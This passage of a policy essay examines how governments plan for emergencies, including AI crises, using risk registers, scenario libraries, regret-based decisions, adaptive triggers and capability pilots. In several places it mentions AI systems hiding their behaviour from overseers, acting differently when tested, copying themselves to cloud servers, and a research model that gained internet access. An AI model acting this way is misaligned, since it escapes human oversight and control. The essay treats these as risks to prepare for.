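The largest change is in the diseases that officials plan for. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the pandemic scenario used to be based on influenza, but planning now includes all five routes of transmission: the respiratory route, the mouth, blood and sexual contact, other physical contact, and carriers such as mosquitoes. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) provides more detail on health risks than the national register. The government has also run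 its largest ever pandemic exercise.

Planning by transmission route is an improvement, because a new pathogen must still reach people somehow, and the route determines whether masks, clean water or insect control will help. There is no similarly short and settled list of the ways an AI system can cause harm.

### Lists that follow the last disaster

In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and interrupting critical hospital care. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes it as potentially one of the largest IT outages in history.

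The CrowdStrike outage prompted the British register's 2026 entry on digital resilience failure (Defence Online, 2026). The Record notes that an earlier edition had already given an accidental technology failure in critical financial market infrastructure a likelihood above 25%. That entry covered only one sector, while the CrowdStrike update affected airlines and hospitals at the same time.

The 2026 register also uses lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from events makes sense, but officials risk copying the last one too closely. The emerging-disease scenario drew on SARS and assumed an outbreak that contact tracing could control. If officials modelled a digital failure only on CrowdStrike, they might assume that the supplier would quickly identify the fault and that everyone would cooperate in fixing it. Neither assumption would be safe for an AI system that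 was hiding its behaviour.

American planners made a similar mistake with a whole set of scenarios. After the attacks of September 2001, federal officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to work out which capabilities the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 involved terrorism, and that this skewed the Target Capabilities List drawn from them towards terrorist threats. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

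If planners value a capability by the number of scenarios in which it helps, its score depends on the mix of scenarios. A capability that helps in all 12 attacks but no other scenario scores 12 out of 15, or 80%, while one that helps only in the three natural disasters scores 20%. With five attacks and five natural disasters, both would score 50%, although neither the capabilities nor the dangers would have changed.

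Planners can make this mistake even if every scenario is plausible and well written. The American list included hurricanes, just as the British one included pandemics, but hurricanes were only one of 15 entries and had little influence on the total.

### The 2023 AI scenarios in late 2026

The British government's first AI scenarios describe the year 2030, and by late 2026 about half the time between their publication and that year had passed. GO-Science didn't offer them as predictions, but readers can still ask whether they covered a wide enough range of possibilities. The comparison below uses the short summaries of the five scenarios.

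| 2023 scenario | What fits late 2026 | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Very capable models sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't expect | The strongest models are not open source |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Large technology firms control the leading systems | Those systems are general, not narrow |
| AI "Wild West" | Many developers in several countries offer models, and criminals use them | The best systems are much more than "moderately capable" |
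| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A few firms control general systems that are spreading quickly and are hard to test | The high safety score looks generous |
| AI Disappoints | People use AI to very different degrees | Progress has been faster than most forecasters expected |

Of GO-Science's five scenarios, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" matches events most closely. GO-Science expected a few large companies to dominate the most advanced AI in the first years, and they have. None of the five scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, which also fits the rivalry between the United States and China.

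The "AI Disappoints" scenario for 2030 no longer looks possible, even if progress stopped tomorrow, because existing systems have already improved much more than "somewhat" since the early 2020s.

Some of what the office described for 2030 happened sooner. In 2023 it wrote that the leading models had limited planning and reasoning abilities. By early 2026 the best models could often carry out long software tasks on their own. The scenario in which highly capable, general systems rapidly become embedded in the economy already fairly describes some of what is happening in 2026. It is hard to measure how much sooner this happened, because a capability score of 5 isn't tied to any particular test.

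None of the summaries mentions AI speeding up the development of AI, which the AI Futures Project thinks was already happening by November 2026. GO-Science did warn that general systems would be difficult to test, but because they have a huge number of possible uses, not because models might recognise a test.

The 2023 scenarios therefore did fairly well on who would control AI and on the range of possible capabilities. This is a modest success, because scenarios ranging from disappointing to highly advanced AI were always likely to include something close to the truth. They were less helpful on timing and on how progress would speed up, which matter to officials deciding what to do first.

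### Emergencies and AI incidents in 2026

The British register covers familiar emergencies well. In its July 2026 review of the past year, the Cabinet Office lists eight examples of events that needed a response from across government, including heatwaves, winter storms, two terrorist attacks, the conflict in the Middle East, and outbreaks of meningitis and hantavirus. Nearly all were types of emergency already in the register. None was an AI incident, although ministers also mention several major cyberattacks.

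A smaller event was a harder test for risk lists and scenarios. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The national register had no entry covering the OpenAI incident. The government's rules didn't require one, because an incident inside one American company doesn't by itself have a substantial effect on the whole of the UK. The science department's loss-of-control scenarios, which Jarvis mentioned to Parliament, might have come closer to describing it, but the government hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell whether any resembled the incident.

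The incident would fit into one of the broad categories for AI safety failures in researchers' lists. But it happened before the model's release, a stage that few entries in the AI Risk Repository cover. Someone using the lists to decide where to look for trouble would probably have looked mainly at products already in use.

The incident also shows that registers built around national emergencies have no natural place for warning signs that do little damage themselves. The government's work on how to report AI near misses, announced in October, might fill that gap.

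### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

Case histories can't show what would have happened without a list or a scenario. Experiments that compare people's judgements before and after they work with scenarios can test this, at least on a small scale.

The decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported some of the best-known experiments on scenarios in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). He asked business students for confidence ranges, each with a low and a high figure that they were fairly sure the true value would fall between. The students generally gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

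This is encouraging because most people's ranges are too narrow. When people say they are 90% sure that a value lies within a range, the value typically falls outside it far more than 10% of the time. But a wider range can still miss the actual value. Someone who widens their unemployment forecast from 4–6% to 3–7% will still be wrong if unemployment reaches 12%.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) later ran three field experiments with professionals who plan transport infrastructure, described in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Scenarios didn't make the experts more or less confident overall. But the experts changed their view of an investment depending on how well it did in the scenario they had just considered, and they came to prefer more flexible options.

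A preference for flexibility would have helped Britain in 2020. The other finding is more worrying, because it means whoever writes the scenarios can influence which investments look good. A transport department that considered only futures with booming trade would probably want more ports.

This is thin evidence for a method that governments and companies have used for half a century. The experiments measured opinions soon after an exercise, and didn't test whether the participants' organisations coped better with a real surprise years later. Better judgement during an exercise also has to lead to action afterwards. Britain held emergency exercises between 2003 and 2018, and Hallett found that the government had failed to learn enough from them.

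## Can a government prepare without ranking the risks?

Officials usually rank risks and then plan for the ones at the top. They can also start with a plan, test it against many possible futures and keep it if it does acceptably well in most of them, even if they can't agree which future is most likely. Researchers developed this approach, called decision making under deep uncertainty, for long-term problems such as water supply and climate change, and a few have begun to apply it to AI.

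### Choosing a plan by regret

Suppose a government is choosing between two ways to prepare for AI incidents. Plan A relies on existing emergency services. Plan B adds specialist staff, backup systems and regular exercises. The losses in the table include the cost of each plan.

| Plan | Loss in a mild future | Loss in a severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |

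*Regret* is the loss under the chosen plan minus the smallest loss possible under any available plan in the same future. If the future is mild, the loss is 10 under plan A and 20 under plan B, so choosing B gives a regret of 10. If it is severe, the loss is 100 under A and 30 under B, so choosing A gives a regret of 70. The *minimax regret* rule, which comes from the statistician L. J. Savage, is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that is B, with a largest regret of 10 compared with 70 for A.

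Choosing by expected loss requires a probability. If the severe future has probability *p*, the expected losses are

*A: 10(1 − p) + 100p = 10 + 90p*

*B: 20(1 − p) + 30p = 20 + 10p*

The two are equal when *p* is 12.5%. Below that A has the lower expected loss, and above it B does.

Expert estimates of AI risk fall on both sides of thresholds like this one. The Australian panel estimated a 10–20% chance of loss of control within five years. In a September 2026 survey, dozens of current and former officials put the chance at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). A minister who put the chance at 10% would choose A, and a colleague who put it at 15% would choose B.

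That disagreement hardly matters, because the plans are almost equally good near the line. At either 10% or 15%, choosing the wrong plan adds only 2 to the expected loss. The disagreement matters much more if one adviser says 1% and another says 40%. B's expected loss is 9.2 higher than A's if 1% is right, but A's is 22 higher than B's if 40% is right. A government that has no idea which adviser to believe has less to lose by choosing B.

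Minimax regret has well-known faults, though. Lempert, Popper and Bankes note in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) that it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and ignores how many people hold a view. A single official could reverse the choice by insisting on including a future in which B lost 1,000 and A lost 10, even if everyone else thought that future absurd.

### Robust decision making

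Lempert and his co-authors, then at RAND, wanted to use regret without leaving the decision to a formula. They call a plan *robust* if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. In their method, robust decision making, a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a guess about how the world works with a choice of plan.

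A later RAND account, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), describes a cycle of four steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans they are considering and the uncertainties they can't control.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each plan under many different sets of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails.
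4. Decision makers weigh the cost of fixing those weaknesses against the benefit, and then adopt the plan or revise it and start again.

RAND tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. In 120 of 200 cases, the plan's total cost was at least 20% above the original best estimate, which counted as failure. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, less of it had to soak into the ground, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected.

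The analysts then kept the plan's early steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25 cases. Even customers who doubted climate change could support it, because they did not have to accept a forecast.

The number of failures depends on which assumptions the analysts varied and how widely, so 120 failures in 200 futures does not imply a 60% chance of failure.

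The method can also show that people are arguing about the wrong thing. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any share above zero, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Members of Congress could judge whether that share would really be zero, even though they couldn't estimate the odds of an attack.

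In both cases RAND had a computer model that calculated dollar figures from a set of assumptions. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI crisis, so anyone who applies the method to AI has to replace the second step with people's judgements of how a plan would fare. The results then depend on the quality of those judgements, and considering more futures does not make up for poor ones.

### Adaptive pathways and warning signs

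The Californian plan did better once the agency could change it. With *adaptive pathways*, planners decide in advance what to change and when. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) applies the method to the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

Planners begin by defining success. For the delta, success meant no floods for 100 years, a water shortage no more than about once a decade, and no damage to nature. Planners then look at what would happen under various scenarios without new policies, and list actions that could help where the results fall short of these goals. For each action they estimate a "sell-by date", when it will stop meeting the goals. The date varies between scenarios, and a rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years from now, but no sooner than 40 and no later than 60. The existing Dutch policy would last about 30 years, and improvements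 to it could add about ten.

The planners then draw the possible sequences of actions in a diagram like a metro map. Each line is an action, and planners have to change to another line when that action is no longer effective. The map shows which early choices would close off later ones. Planners pick a few preferred routes and work out what they must do now to keep those routes open. They also choose *signposts*, which are facts to monitor, and *triggers*, which are the values at which they will act.

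London's flood defences are managed this way. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check indicators such as sea level and the condition of the defences every five years, and update the plan every ten. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full update, in which officials brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. Until that decision, they are keeping every option open, including two sites for a new barrier.

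The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven signposts for AI, including scheming (secretly pursuing goals while appearing to cooperate), manipulation and deception. These are harder to monitor than a river's water level, because an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The other difficulty is that a trigger has to come early enough for the government to build whatever it will need. METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete grew 180-fold in 23 months, or about 15-fold a year. At that pace, a government that needed a year to prepare would have to start when AI could manage tasks one-fifteenth as long as the ones it feared. If officials thought the danger began with 150-hour tasks, they should set the trigger at 10 hours, a length the best models had passed by February 2026. The trend could change, and the danger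 may not depend on task length at all. But AI planners may have one or two years before their existing policy stops working, compared with about 30 for Dutch planners.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if AI reaches a stated level of capability. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model without stronger safeguards if tests show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer doesn't have to predict when a model will reach that level, because the test results determine when the promise applies. This works much like a trigger in an adaptive plan, but AI companies, rather than governments, were the first to adopt such commitments.

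In their August 2026 paper on AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues see several weaknesses in these commitments. Companies set different thresholds, and outsiders can't reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Competition also makes the promises hard to keep. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. People who couldn't agree on a probability may also disagree about a threshold, or about whether a model has reached it.

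Governments could verify and enforce the promises, but they lack most of the means to do so. The Future Society, an advocacy group, points out that California, New York and the European Union have passed rules requiring AI incident reports, but no US federal plan covers what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. In November 2026, California and members of Congress proposed emergency shutdown powers. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the proposals don't specify what evidence would justify using the powers.

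### A pilot for AI crises

*Capability-based planning* starts with what a government would need to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely that is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to switch the machines off. If they can't answer one of these questions, they have found a gap in the government's preparations.

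Mengesha and colleagues built a pilot version of this for four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They prioritized variety over likelihood. For each class, they chose three axes with two values each and looked for published scenarios to fit the eight resulting combinations. The axes for loss of control were whether few or many actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself. If several scenarios fitted one combination, they preferred the more severe. The finished library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

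They also listed 65 response capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions about each capability. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? The rater then scores how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do, each on a three-point scale.

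A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The pilot compared five rules and calculated the share of scenarios in which each capability met each rule.

| Rule | A capability counts if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | it changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | it helps and costs only money and effort |
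| Load-bearing | it helps and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | it helps, has no substitute, and the scenario is existential |

Coordination ranked near the top under most of the rules. The leading capabilities were mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If that result held up, a government could start working on coordination before deciding how cautious to be or how likely any of the crises were.

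The results were very different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met it in 4% of scenarios (about one in the library), while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32% (about nine). This makes sense because coordination helps in almost any crisis but seldom ends one. A government that funded only the measures ranked highest under the other rules might coordinate well but be unable to stop the system.

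The crises also differed in how much a government could improvise. The gap between the capabilities the scenarios required and those a government could put together in time was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Health services and cyber agencies already exist, and some of their work would be useful in these crises.

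Mengesha and colleagues call these numbers illustrative. Their own team did the rating, and it covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, so the worst-case column is based on very little data. Many of the ratings are also guesses about things no government has tried. Another team could easily rank the capabilities differently, and coordination might no longer rank first once somebody rated the other 52.

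A larger panel would fix some of this, but it wouldn't remove the influence of the scenario library itself. The pilot gives every scenario the same weight, so the mix of scenarios affects the results. If every combination of axis values has a scenario, an axis with two values splits the scenarios in half. Half the loss-of-control scenarios would then involve AI that has already improved itself, whether a forecaster thinks the chance of that is 5% or 95%. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the composition of the library "becomes the implicit weighting", but argue that critics can see the bias and change it because the axes are declared. The US National Planning Scenarios had a similar bias, since most of them concerned terrorism, but they had no declared axes for critics to examine.

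One way to check the library is to compare its scenarios with the futures that the British government already takes seriously. In a first attempt, every scenario could occur in at least two of the five worlds in *AI Scenarios 2030*. But most fitted "Take-Off" better than "Slow Burn", so an official who expects slow progress could reasonably say that the exercise leans towards fast progress.

### What governments already do

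British emergency planning already relies partly on building capabilities to deal with consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and casualties. The 2026 register has more information on these shared consequences than earlier editions.

The government also examined all 23 of the country's response capabilities in its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's July report on resilience. For the first time, a dedicated team tried to find faults in the assessment. A parallel exercise for local responders covers areas including evacuation, floods, excess deaths and the loss of telecoms or water. The national results are internal, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 23 capabilities were adequate.

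This approach still depends on ranked risks, because officials judge the capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, which come from the same system as the register. The register treats AI as a chronic risk, so there is no public worst-case AI scenario to test them against. A "cyber" capability might be adequate against a criminal gang but useless against an AI system that was copying itself. Mengesha and colleagues still think the assessment is the natural place to add AI scenarios, since the procedure exists and only the scenarios are missing. The Cabinet Office is also considering multiple scenarios for each risk, and changes to its method are due from 2027.

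In the United States, most of the work has come from researchers. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued that the federal government could prepare for AI emergencies without knowing their exact nature or timing, as it does for terrorism. The think tank CNAS (2025) named three capacities to build: awareness of what AI can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response.

RAND published an outline for loss-of-control response planning in October 2025. It covers that kind of crisis in more depth than the pilot does, but doesn't cover the others. The same month, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on four runs of an exercise in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers during a "robot insurgency". The players wanted three things in place before such a crisis: rapid analysis of AI and cyber evidence, infrastructure that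 could withstand disruption, and a detailed response plan. An exercise like this can't show that those are the right three, but the players' views are useful evidence because they had just had to manage without them.

### Is robustness worth the cost?

Robust plans can be expensive. In the example at the start, plan B costs 10 more than plan A if the future is mild. If the severe future has only a 1% chance, B's expected loss is nearly twice A's (20.1 against 10.9). A government that bought such protection against every imaginable harm would soon run out of money for the likely ones.

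Some of the most useful preparations are cheap, which makes ranking the risks less necessary. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators would work in an emergency. They expect both to cost relatively little. Adaptive plans also postpone spending until there is a reason for it. In California, monitoring and updating removed about three-quarters of the failures without changing the plan's early steps. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) goes further and treats resilience as part of competing in AI rather than a hindrance to it.

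Officials still need at least a rough idea of the odds when deciding on expensive measures, such as backup computing for every hospital. The pilot's coarse ratings can put capabilities in order, but officials can't use them to decide how much to spend on each. As with the safeguard against "Take-Off", they may only need to judge whether the probability is above a threshold, here 12.5%.

### Does likelihood come back in?

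Critics can say that choosing which futures to consider already involves judging their likelihood. Suppose plan B includes a power to shut down data centres, and someone proposes a third future in which officials use it after a false alarm. B loses 90 in that future and A loses 10. B's largest regret is now 80, against 70 for A, so the minimax rule now selects A instead of B. The choice of plan therefore depends on whether people find the false alarm plausible enough to include.

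Lempert, Popper and Bankes would include doubtful futures at first, because leaving out an important one does more damage than including an impossible one. If the result depends on one of these futures, analysts examine it closely and drop it if it isn't plausible. Lempert and his colleagues don't claim to remove judgement, but they want people who choose a plan to know which futures they have "implicitly classed as unimportant".

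The critics are right about strict minimax regret, but their objection applies less to robust decision making, which treats a far-fetched future as something to investigate. Robust decision making also requires less of the people involved, who must decide whether a false alarm is plausible enough to plan for, without settling whether its chance is 3% or 8%.

### Harms that move faster than the response

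General preparation may fail if a crisis is over before anyone can respond, or if too many things have to go right. In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each had a 90% chance of working and they failed independently, the response would work only about 28% of the time (0.9^12). If each had a 99% chance, the response would still fail about one time in nine.

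Governments can do some of the work before an incident starts. Monitoring, verification and stronger security are useful as soon as a developer decides to do something risky, while containment begins only after something has gone wrong. Ministers can also save hours of argument by settling in advance who may order a shutdown. They will give that order more readily if they know that hospitals and power companies can manage without the affected systems, so ordinary resilience can speed up the response to an AI crisis as well as limit the damage.

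These replies work for a fast crisis that somebody notices. They don't help much with an AI system that hides what it is doing until it is too late to contain, as in "Take-Off", because no trigger is reached and nobody calls the emergency meeting. The remaining protection is to make such a system less likely to exist or escape. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes prevention in its emergency advice. It recommends that governments and developers protect model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, and build security into AI systems from the start.
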